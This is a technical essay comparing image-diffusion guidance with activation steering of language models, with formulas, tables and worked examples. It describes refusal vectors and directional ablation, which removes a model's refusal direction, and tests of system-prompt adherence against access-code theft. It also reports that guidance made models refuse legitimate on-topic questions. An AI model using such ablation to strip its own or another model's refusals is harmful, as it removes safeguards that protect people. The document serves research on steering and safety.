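# What image-diffusion guidance teaches about steering language model activations safely

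## How diffusion guidance and activation steering work

Diffusion guidance and activation steering both control a trained generative model while it runs, without retraining it. At each step of generating an image, diffusion guidance exaggerates the difference that the user's prompt makes. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the numbers that pass between a language model's layers, for example to make the model more honest or less likely to help with a dangerous request. Both methods multiply a difference by a number that the person running the model has to choose.

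Image researchers have studied the guidance multiplier since 2021 and know a fair amount about what goes wrong when it is set too high or applied at the wrong moment. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the choice of steering strength for language models as one that "remains largely heuristic". Steering can switch a chatbot's refusals on or off and can shift its honesty or personality, so a poor setting is a safety problem as well as a quality problem. How far the lessons from image models apply to language models depends on how similar the two mechanisms are.

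### Making an image out of noise

A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Training runs in the opposite direction. The trainer takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ · x₀ + bₜ · ε, with aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

As the step number t rises from 1 to its maximum T, aₜ shrinks towards 0 and bₜ grows towards 1, until nothing of the photograph is left. The noise level, meaning the amount of noise in the image at a given step, therefore rises with t. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained a network to predict the noise in an image at 1,000 noise levels, using the squared error between predicted and true noise as the loss. Diffusion models already existed, but this paper showed that they could produce high-quality images.

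To generate a new image, the sampler begins with pure noise at t = T. The network makes its prediction, ε(xₜ), and subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ · ε(xₜ)) / aₜ

The sampler moves a small part of the way towards that estimate, adds a little fresh noise (some later samplers skip this), and repeats from the new position. It takes small steps because early estimates are poor. As Dieleman (2023) explains in *The geometry of diffusion guidance*, the network predicts an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. At the start, almost any image could have, so the average is blurry. Each step rules out some candidates, which makes the next estimate sharper.

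The order in which image features appear matters a good deal for guidance. Ho and colleagues observed that "large scale image features appear first and details appear last". They also took partly denoised images at various noise levels and completed each one several times. Completions of the same image shared only large-scale features when they started from a high noise level, and differed only in fine detail when they started from a low one.

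Diffusion models generate images from coarse to fine because most of the variation in a natural image is in broad shapes (low spatial frequencies) and little is in texture (high ones), while the noise is equally strong at every scale. Adding noise therefore hides the texture first and the shapes last. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that sampling reverses this process, so the model produces low frequencies first and then fills in high frequencies that fit them. Dieleman's *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) uses the same split into frequencies to describe this order.

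Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this for large text-to-image models in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*. Their noise level σ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0. They split images into five frequency bands and checked when the running estimate in each band begins to resemble the finished picture, after subtracting what all pictures for the same prompt share. In the model FLUX.1-dev, the two coarsest bands passed a cosine similarity of 0.5 while σ was still above 0.95. The next two passed it while σ was above 0.9, and the finest only once σ was below 0.87. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were settled by a σ of about 0.97.

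They then kept the prompt, redrew either the coarse or the fine part of the starting noise, and ran the sampler again. The composition stayed when they redrew the fine part, with a similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 over the first steps, but similarity fell to within 0.04 of zero when they redrew the coarse part. This held on all four models they tested. It is stronger evidence than watching blurs turn into pictures, because it shows which part of the noise determines the composition.

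*Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) also reports that disturbing the generation process early changes the content of the image substantially more often than disturbing it late. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) examines what happens when noise is added to an image and the model regenerates it. As the amount of noise grows, local features change smoothly, but the class of the object changes abruptly at a characteristic noise level. Some local features of the original object remain in the new one.

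### Guidance with a classifier, and without one

A model that only removes noise will produce an arbitrary plausible picture. To control what the picture shows, the user supplies a condition c. In early work c was a class label such as "malamute", and now it is usually a text prompt. The network takes c as an extra input and returns a conditional prediction, ε(xₜ, c), or an unconditional prediction, ε(xₜ), if c is left out.

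Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted something that the rival image generators of the day, generative adversarial networks (GANs), already had: a setting that gives up some variety in exchange for better individual pictures. Their answer was classifier guidance. They trained a separate classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate the probability p(y | xₜ) that a half-made image belongs to class y. The gradient of the log of that probability points in the direction in which the pixels would have to change for the classifier to become more confident. The sampler adds this gradient, times a scale s, to the direction it was going to take anyway:

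∇ log p(xₜ) + s · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The first term is the direction that makes the image more probable overall. A noise prediction already contains it, since ∇ log p(xₜ) is approximately −ε(xₜ) / bₜ, so in terms of noise the rule reads

ε̂ = ε(xₜ) − s · bₜ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

By the rules of probability, the scale s should equal 1. But when Dhariwal and Nichol used s = 1, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% even though the images plainly did not show it, so they had to raise the scale. A scale above 1 in effect replaces p(y | xₜ) with p(y | xₜ) raised to the power s, which favours images that clearly belong to their class.

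The classifier must work on noisy images, which rules out most ready-made ones. Following its gradient can also produce adversarial examples, images that the classifier assigns to the class even though they don't look like it. The standard scores for image quality also rely on a classifier, so Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, suspected that a method that follows classifier gradients might raise those scores by fooling the classifier behind them.

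They removed the classifier with Bayes' rule. The probability of the condition given the image is proportional to p(xₜ | c) / p(xₜ). Taking logs and then gradients turns that ratio into a subtraction:

∇ log p(c | xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)

The right-hand side needs only the conditional and unconditional predictions, and the diffusion model can supply both. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) starts from the unconditional prediction and travels through the conditional one and beyond:

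ε̃ = ε(xₜ) + γ · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]

Here γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, γ = 1 gives ordinary prompted sampling, and larger values extrapolate beyond the prompted prediction. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one pixel without the prompt and 0.3 with it. With γ = 4 the sampler uses 0.6, which is higher than either prediction.

One network learns both predictions. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the condition with an empty placeholder in a random share of cases, so that the network also learned to predict without it. Shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was consistently worse. The main drawback is that each sampling step needs two passes through the network instead of one. Some newer models, including FLUX.1-dev, avoid the second pass because they were trained to imitate guided output, with the guidance scale as an input. Many image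 tools also let the user replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what should not appear.

The derivation from Bayes' rule motivates the method but does not prove that it is correct. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two learned predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier, because the network is not constrained to make it one. They justified the method by showing in experiments that it works.

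Papers write the scale in two ways, and mixing them up is easy. Ho and Salimans use

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c) − w · ε(xₜ)

in which w = 0 means ordinary prompted sampling. The formula is identical to the one above with γ = 1 + w, so their strongly guided samples at w = 3 have a guidance scale of γ = 4.

### Hidden states and steering vectors

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The transformer, the design behind current chatbots, turns each token of the text so far into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector h. Attention adds information gathered from that token and the ones before it. A feed-forward network then adds the result of a computation on that token alone. Leaving out some rescaling, for the token at position i:

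h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ at the next layer = h̃ᵢ + FeedForward(h̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Each layer only adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. This design makes steering possible because a vector added at layer 13 is still part of the sum at the last layer, together with whatever the layers in between computed in response to it.

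In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed that two short prompts can be enough to find a useful steering vector. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a different text. The model then completed "I hate you because" affectionately. They started with GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, whose hidden states are 1,600 numbers long. They cite earlier work on vector arithmetic, including a "smile" direction in image generators from 2016, and name the 2020 Plug-and-Play Language Model as another forerunner. That method used a separate classifier to push a language model's hidden states towards a chosen attribute, so it is fairly similar to classifier guidance.

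A vector computed from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", is noisy because the prompts differ in more ways than the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery et al. (2023; also cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) instead averaged over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one matching the behaviour and the other opposing it. They read the hidden states at the answer letter.

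The reasoning behind the average goes like this. Suppose that a model represents a behaviour such as refusal as a direction in the space of hidden states, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The hidden state on a given text is then roughly a sum of what all the texts share, what is peculiar to this text, and some amount of the behaviour. Averaging over many texts washes out the peculiarities. Subtracting the average for texts without the behaviour removes the shared part. What remains is the difference-of-means steering vector:

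v = (mean of h over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of h over examples without it)

The subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common on average. If the harmful requests in a dataset are also longer than the harmless ones, v also reflects the difference in length. Panickssery and colleagues use matched pairs to prevent this. Others use unmatched sets. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector at every layer for each template token between the instruction and the reply, then kept the one that worked best on held-out instructions.

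Steering success also depends on where one reads the hidden states. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) held the intervention fixed and varied only the source of the vector across three models and four families of tasks, and success changed substantially. The strongest vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour or continue it. The mere presence of the behaviour in the source text did not explain success.

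With v in hand, the basic intervention is one addition:

h′ = h + α · v

The steering coefficient α sets the strength. At α = 0 the vector has no effect, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Turner and colleagues added the vector at the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues at every position after the prompt, and Arditi and colleagues at every position, in each case at one chosen layer. These differences make values of α hard to compare between papers, and so do differences in how the vector is scaled. If v keeps its natural length, α = 1 shifts a hidden state by exactly the distance between the two averages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead rescales the vector to length 1, so α = 1 can be a much smaller or larger push, depending on the model and layer.

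Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding it. Arditi and colleagues call this directional ablation. With v̂ for the steering vector rescaled to length 1, the quantity v̂ᵀh measures how far the hidden state extends along it, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (v̂ᵀh) · v̂

They applied it at every layer and every position, so that the model could never represent the direction at all.

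A toy example with two-number hidden states shows how the operations differ. Let the average be (3, 1) on refused requests and (1, 1) on requests the model answers, so that v = (2, 0). A new request produces h = (1.5, 4). Adding v with α = 1 gives (3.5, 4), whose first number is higher than the refusal average of 3. Ablation gives (0, 4). This is the same as adding v with α = −0.75, except that ablation's coefficient depends on the hidden state and so varies between requests. The resulting zero also overshoots the average for answered requests, whose first number is 1.

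### Measuring the results

Guidance or steering can produce the intended effect while degrading something else, so experiments need at least two measurements, one of the intended effect and one of the damage.

For images, the usual scores come from running pictures through Inception-V3, an image classifier. The Inception score rewards a set of images in which the classifier is sure about each picture and the set as a whole covers many classes:

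IS = exp(average over images x of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

The Inception Score is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities for one picture differ from those for the whole set. A higher score is better, but the score doesn't measure variety within a class. Dhariwal and Nichol note that a model that memorised a small part of its training data would still score well.

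The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the classifier's internal features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, but FID rises both when images look wrong and when they are too alike, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two problems. Precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real images, and recall is the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. A generator that produces the same flawless image of a dog every time has high precision and very low recall.

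Text has no set of scores as settled as those for images. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge whether steering produced the intended behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they displayed, and on multiple-choice questions they recorded the probability the steered model assigned to the matching answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a judge model label whether the concept was present in each sampled text, then averaged the labels. For refusal, a cruder method is to search the output for phrases like "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues did this, but such a search counts gibberish as compliance, so they added a second model to check whether the output was harmful.

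Coherence is whether the text still reads as sensible language. A judge model can rate it, or a separate language model can compute the text's perplexity, which is low when each token is easy to predict from the ones before. Turner and colleagues used perplexity under a GPT-3 model. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee coherence, since a phrase that repeats forever is also very easy to predict.

Cross-entropy looks at the steered model's predictions instead of its output. The experimenter feeds the model ordinary text, and records how much probability it gives to each token that really comes next:

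CE = −(1/n) · Σ log p(next token | text so far)

A rise in cross-entropy means steering has made the model worse at predicting language in general. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured it on a million tokens of web text. Capability benchmarks measure the same damage on tasks closer to everyday use. The most common is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues used ten questions from each subject. The drop in benchmark scores under steering shows how much capability the model has lost.

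None of these text measures captures variety across outputs, as recall does for images. They score each output separately and average the scores, so a steered model that gives the same good answer to every request for a story would pass them all. Arditi and colleagues, like many others, always chose the most probable token when generating, which yields one output per prompt, so they could not measure variety among responses to the same prompt.

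### The two rules side by side

CFG can also start from the conditional prediction, as Duan and colleagues write it, and in that form it lines up with steering term by term:

Guidance: ε̃ = ε(xₜ, c) + (γ − 1) · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]

Steering: h′ = h + α · [mean h with the behaviour − mean h without it]

The counterpart of α is γ − 1, and each rule has no effect when its multiplier is zero. The bracketed differences they multiply are less alike. Guidance recomputes its difference at every step from the image in progress, using a network trained to make both predictions. A steering vector is computed from other texts, stays the same whatever the model is writing, and is added to the activations of a network that, as Turner and colleagues note, was not trained for such additions. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that plain addition therefore does not adjust for how much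 of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can leave two prompts with quite different amounts of it. This raises the question of how much of what image researchers know about γ still holds for α when the difference it multiplies is fixed.

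## Which difference is amplified, and where it is applied

CFG and activation steering differ both in where they get the difference they amplify and in which part of the network they apply it to. A third method, which applies CFG to a language model's output, shares one of these features with each, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the two features.

### Guidance on the next token

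Just before it assigns probabilities, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied CFG to these scores. For every new token they ran the model once with the prompt c and once without it, then extrapolated:

guided logits = logits without c + γ · [logits with c − logits without c]

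Guiding a language model doesn't require the training with empty prompts that image models need, because a language model can continue a text from any starting point. Researchers can leave the prompt out or replace it with a negative prompt, as image tools do.

Suppose that a developer gives a chatbot a safety prompt. For a certain request, the log-odds of refusing (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying) are 1 with the prompt and −1 without it. If each choice comes down to a single token, the log-odds are the difference between two logits, so guidance extrapolates them by the same rule. With γ = 1.5 they become

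−1 + 1.5 · [1 − (−1)] = 2

which raises the probability of refusal from 0.73 to 0.88. With γ = 3 the log-odds are 5 and the probability is 0.99.

Now suppose a user asks for a cake recipe, and the log-odds of refusing are −6 with or without the safety prompt. The difference is zero, so guidance leaves the log-odds at −6 for any γ. Most steering methods, however, compute a refusal vector once and reuse it, so they shift the hidden states by the same amount for the recipe as for the dangerous request.

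The choice of layer is a separate matter. Logits are a linear function of the last hidden state (after a final rescaling), so extrapolating the logits is the same as extrapolating that hidden state. Writing h(c) for its value with the prompt and h(∅) for its value without:

h′ = h(c) + (γ − 1) · [h(c) − h(∅)]

This is the steering rule applied at the end of the network, with a new vector for each token. Since no layers come afterwards, the guided logits affect later text only through the token the sampler picks. A steering vector added at an earlier layer also affects later tokens through attention, and the layers above it may not respond in proportion to α.

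A vector added at one layer also doesn't reproduce what a prompt does. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) tracked how far prompts and steering vectors moved the hidden states from their usual values. The shift from prompts began in the early layers and grew with depth, while a steering vector caused a local disturbance at the layer where it was added.

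| Method | What it changes | Source of the difference | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG on images | The predicted noise | Two predictions for the current noisy image | The sampler adjusts the whole image slightly and repeats |
| CFG on logits | The scores for the next token | Two predictions for the current text | The sampler picks one token and keeps it |
| Activation steering | Hidden states at chosen layers | Averages over other texts | The remaining layers process the changed states |

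### Does it make models follow their system prompts?

A system prompt is a developer's instructions to a chatbot, and chatbots often ignore parts of it. Sanchez and colleagues gave GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot, edited instructions such as a request for sad responses, and used its default instructions as the negative prompt. They asked 71 people to compare guided and unguided answers. At γ = 3, the guided answers got 75% of the votes for following the system prompt, and the two kinds of answer were about equally relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to fall at γ = 4.

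Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open chat model. In most cases, they used the same conversation without its system prompt as the negative prompt. They also added a plausibility cut-off, which allows only tokens whose probability under ordinary prompting is at least a tenth of the most probable token's.

A cut-off is used because extrapolation can favour absurd tokens. Guidance weights each token by its prompted probability to the power γ, divided by its unprompted probability to the power γ − 1. If γ = 3, a sensible token with probability 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it gets a weight of 0.5³ / 0.4² ≈ 0.8. A token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 gets a weight of 10, so the sampler would favour it even though it is nearly impossible with or without the prompt. The cut-off excludes this token because 0.001 is far below 0.1 × 0.5.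 In practice, Mu and colleagues found that the cut-off brought only modest gains.

The table gives their pass rates in percent. The last two columns are for the same model after further training to follow system prompts. Ranges cover two choices of negative prompt.

| Test | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Trained, γ = 1 | Trained, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions, such as format | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
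| Distracting examples of other tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| Handwritten requests, many in conflict with the prompt | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Attempts to steal or bypass an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Rules under pressure from the user | 62.3 | 61.8–63.5 | 60.7–63.3 | 85.3 | 84.4–86.1 |

Mu and colleagues describe the gains on the original model as consistent, but only the first two rows improve by clearly more than the statistical uncertainty. In those tests, the model mainly has to keep track of its instructions. Guidance helped much less when users contradicted or attacked the prompt, which is when a safety prompt matters most. Further training also helped far more than guidance on three of the five tests, and guidance added little after that training.

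In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrasted a custom system prompt with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". They tested five open models at strengths equivalent to γ = 2 and γ = 3. At γ = 2, strict accuracy on checkable instructions rose in every model, by between 1.1 and 8.5 points. At γ = 3, it fell below the unguided score in four of the five.

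Dong and colleagues also told models to answer questions in one domain, such as medicine, and refuse all others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18% of off-topic questions without guidance, 61% at γ = 2 and 81% at γ = 3. It accepted 99% of on-topic questions without guidance, 73% at γ = 2 and 44% at γ = 3. They write that this acceptance rate stayed stable or rose, but in their own figures it fell for all five models.

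Guidance had a similar side effect on personas. Qwen-2.5-14B, told to play a student who is weak at mathematics, still solved 91% of grade-school problems. With guidance at γ = 3, it solved 11%, which fit the persona. But guidance also lowered its accuracy when it was told to play a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

CFG reduces variety in text as it does in images. Sanchez and colleagues had a small code-writing model attempt 164 programming tasks many times each. With γ = 1.1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt rose from 11.0% to 11.8%, but the share solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%. The model no longer solved some hard tasks that it had occasionally solved without guidance. These results measure the effect directly in a language model, but for guidance on logits rather than activation steering.

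The average effect of guidance can hide large differences between prompts. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) studied LLaDA, a language model that starts from a blank text and fills it in over many steps, much as an image model removes noise. In each of 13 groups of 200 prompts, some prompts succeeded only with guidance, some failed only with guidance, some succeeded either way, and some failed either way.

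Despite these results, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that CFG is not widely used in running large language models. One obvious obstacle is that it roughly doubles the computation.

### What else the difference contains

Legitimate answers plausibly fell because guidance multiplies the whole difference between the default prompt to be helpful and the custom prompt to refuse most topics. That difference includes some general reluctance to help as well as the intended boundary.

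Image guidance has the same problem in a better-understood form. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), Karras, Aittala and colleagues argue that CFG improves image quality, as well as the match to the prompt, because the unconditional prediction is less accurate. It has to cover every kind of image and usually gets only a small share of the training. One of their image models had an FID of 2.56 with a class label and 11.67 without one. The difference between the two predictions therefore points towards both the requested class and the regions that the model has learned well. Pushing towards the class reduces variety because it favours the most typical members.

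To separate the two effects, they kept the label on both sides and replaced the unconditional prediction with that of a smaller, less trained version of the same model. They call this autoguidance:

guided prediction = weak(xₜ, c) + γ · [strong(xₜ, c) − weak(xₜ, c)]

Both models are conditioned on the label, so the difference between their predictions contains mostly the errors that the weak model makes more often. Where their predictions match, guidance changes nothing. At its best setting, CFG lowered the FID from 2.56 to 2.23. Autoguidance lowered it to 1.34, using a weak model one size smaller with a sixteenth of the training. Autoguidance also works without labels, where it cut the FID from 11.67 to 3.86, so its benefit cannot come only from matching the prompt.

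The weak model must have the same kind of flaw as the model it guides, but to a greater degree. Karras and colleagues damaged a good model by randomly switching off 5% of its units, which raised its FID (lower is better) from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10% switched off brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance also undid the damage when they added noise to the input instead. But when one copy had missing units and the other had noisy input, guidance didn't help at any strength.

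Contrastive decoding, a similar technique for language models, compares a strong model's predictions with a weak one's. Mu and colleagues took their plausibility cut-off from it.

For a steering vector, the negative examples correspond to the unconditional prediction. If the positive examples are harmful requests and the negative ones are harmless requests, v can contain the harmfulness of the topic as well as the decision to refuse. The matched pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used remove differences in topic, but the two examples in each pair still differ in their answer letter. If the answer that matches the target behavior is usually A, v will contain a preference for A.

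Differences in answer quality can enter a steering vector in the same way. To train their model, Mu and colleagues paired good answers from GPT-4o with bad ones from Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. A steering vector built from such pairs would contain every systematic difference between the two models, not just how well they follow the system prompt.

The remedy in both fields is to choose a baseline that lacks only the thing to be amplified. Mu and colleagues did this in one test, where the system prompt described a guessing game and listed rules such as not revealing the answer. Their negative prompt kept the description of the game but deleted the rules, so that guidance would amplify only the rules.

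### Averages and classifier weights

A researcher can also steer along the weights of a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect a behaviour from hidden states, instead of along a difference of averages. This resembles classifier guidance and raises the same concern that Ho and Salimans had about that method, which is that steering may fool the classifier without producing the intended result.

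Classifier-free guidance (CFG) doesn't use a classifier's gradient, and at γ = 1.3 it reached an FID of 2.43, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model. Good scores therefore don't require an adversarial attack on a classifier, although classifier guidance may still have benefited from one.

Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, showed that the results of classifier guidance depend heavily on the classifier. They generated single numbers belonging to two classes, using the same diffusion model and starting noise each time. Different classifiers produced entirely different paths, and a poor linear classifier sent a substantial share of samples to the wrong class. They also found that CFG, which uses no separate classifier, pushes samples away from the boundary between classes, as classifier guidance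 does.

If a linear probe scores an activation h as w·h + b, the gradient of the score with respect to h is w. Adding α·w to h raises the score by α‖w‖² regardless of how the model's behavior changes, so a rise in that probe's score is not evidence that steering has worked.

A probe's weights can also point in a different direction from the behaviour. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the behaviour plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference in means is along (1, 0), since the noise averages out. Steering along the probe's weights also lowers the second number, which raises the probe's score even though that number is unrelated to the behaviour.

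Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the two kinds of vector. They first proved that, for pairs of positive and negative hidden states h₊ and h₋, the vector v that minimises the average of

‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖²

is the mean difference. This follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error. It shows that the mean difference best moves negative states onto positive ones, but not that it best changes behaviour.

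Im and Li then steered a small Llama chat model on seven behaviours. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked better than classifier weights for all seven. For refusal, the average probability of the matching answer was 88% with the mean difference and 79% with classifier weights. Part of this gap may be due to the vectors' lengths rather than their directions. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, but the classifier's was much shorter, and Im and Li multiplied each by at most 3. When the model wrote free answers, the mean difference worked better on four behaviours, including refusal, and the classifier weights worked better on three.

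On refusal questions that the unsteered model already tended to answer as intended, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of the right answer by 34 points. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the loss was 44 points. A developer who uses the mean difference to steer every request towards refusal could therefore weaken refusals that were already sound. Classifier weights slightly improved results on such questions for all seven behaviours. The mean difference still did better overall because it corrected so many wrong answers.

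### One steering method for text and images

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, tested hidden-state steering in both kinds of model. Their method, Activation Transport, treats each number in the hidden state separately. It collects the values that the number takes on source texts (say, toxic ones) and on target texts (non-toxic ones), sorts both lists, pairs them by rank and fits a straight line:

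T(a) = ω · a + β

A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far to move from a to T(a). With ω = 1, the rule adds a constant, and Rodríguez and colleagues show that most earlier steering methods have this form. They also list methods that set an activation value to a fixed number or scale it down, and a version of representation engineering that computes a new difference for each input, as CFG does.

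Letting ω vary makes the shift depend on the current state. Suppose the source values have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target values have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A constant shift adds 5 to every value, so −4 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 9, both far from the usual target values. Activation Transport uses ω = 0.5 and β = 5, which maps −4 to 3 and 4 to 7.

In Llama 3 8B, full transport (λ = 1) reduced toxic continuations from 5.8% to 1.35%, while the MMLU score fell from 65.3% to 64.5%. Full transport also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 25.5% to 33.2%. A constant shift did almost as well, with 1.38% toxic continuations and 32.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, so varying the push added little on these two tests. Varying it mattered more when the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B to write about a chosen concept, such as football. Activation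 Transport worked best at λ ≈ 1, as the theory predicts, while the constant shift needed λ ≈ 2.5.

They then applied the same procedure to the hidden states of two image generators, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 Schnell. In Stable Diffusion XL, full transport raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to about 95% and kept about 80% of the original similarity to the prompt. This is good evidence that hidden-state steering works in both kinds of network. It is weaker evidence that findings on γ carry over to α, because the method changes the image model's hidden states and not its guidance.

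The same experiments included a vector based on a classifier's weights, which bears on Ho and Salimans's concern. In Llama 3 8B it cut toxicity to 1.6%, as measured by a toxicity classifier that was not used to build the vector. Toxicity also fell sharply when a language model was the judge, so the vector did more than fool the classifier it was built from. In the image models it produced the requested styles, but it tended to exaggerate them and distort what the picture showed. It removed unwanted objects, such as a pink elephant, only at strengths that destroyed the rest of the image.

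## Strength: what a larger coefficient does

The guidance scale γ began as an exponent. By Bayes' rule, sampling with a prompt means drawing images x in proportion to p(x) · p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that the condition c applies to the image. Ho and Salimans wanted a distribution that gives the second factor more weight:

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^γ

Suppose two images are equally probable without a prompt, and a perfect classifier would call the first a malamute with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.45. Ordinary prompted sampling (γ = 1) produces the first image twice as often as the second. With γ = 4, it appears 2⁴ = 16 times as often. CFG was meant to sample from this distribution, which statisticians call a tilted distribution, but it does not do so exactly, as the next section explains.

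Tilting makes the typical picture clearer but the pictures less varied. With a high exponent, for example, sampling rarely produces a half-hidden malamute, even though that is a valid picture of the breed. Ho and Salimans computed tilted distributions for a toy problem with three classes of points on a plane. As the exponent grew, each class shrank and moved away from the others. They wanted an equivalent of low-temperature sampling, which makes other generators favour their most probable outputs. The obvious ways to do this in a diffusion model, such as adding less noise during sampling, produce blurry images.

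### The ImageNet sweep

To test the effect of guidance strength, Ho and Salimans trained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at two image sizes. They generated 50,000 images at each guidance scale and scored them using FID, where lower is better, and the Inception score (IS), where higher is better.

| γ | w | FID, 64×64 | IS, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | IS, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
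| 1.0 | 0 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | **1.55** | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.04 | 79 | 3.03 | 133 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 3.03 | 93 | **2.43** | 158 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.74 | 119 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 12.60 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3.0 | 2 | 21.03 | 226 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 24.83 | 250 | 19.77 | 407 |
| 5.0 | 4 | 26.22 | **260** | 21.53 | **421** |

FID was best with very weak guidance, at γ = 1.1 for the small images and 1.3 for the larger ones. The Inception score kept rising up to γ = 5, the strongest setting tested. The best settings differ because only FID penalises a loss of variety within a class.

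The useful range is narrow when measured by FID. At 128×128, γ = 2 already gave a slightly worse FID than no guidance, and at 64×64 so did γ = 1.2.

### Steering in a simplified model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering also tilts a distribution, at least in a language model simple enough to analyse. They divide the vocabulary into equal-sized groups, one per concept. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from a single concept. A token has one probability after any context from its own concept and a lower one after any other.

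The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies h by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention and no stack of layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities exactly match those in its training data.

Since the logits are linear in h, adding α · v to h adds α · M(z) to the logit of each token z. Here M(z) is the token's average log-probability over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. The steered probabilities are therefore

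p_α(z | context) ∝ p(z | context) · exp(α · M(z))

The last factor is a ratio raised to the power α. The ratio is the token's typical probability in positive contexts divided by its typical probability in negative ones. The tilted distribution for images has the same form. It multiplies each image's probability under ordinary prompted sampling by the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) raised to the power γ − 1. This is the closest mathematical link between the two methods, although M(z) stays the same in every context.

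M(z) is positive for tokens of the target concept, and zero or negative for all others. Suppose we steer a model towards joy, and its possible next tokens are "the", "glad" and "ecstatic". Their logits are (2, 0, −2), and their values of M are (0, 1, 2).

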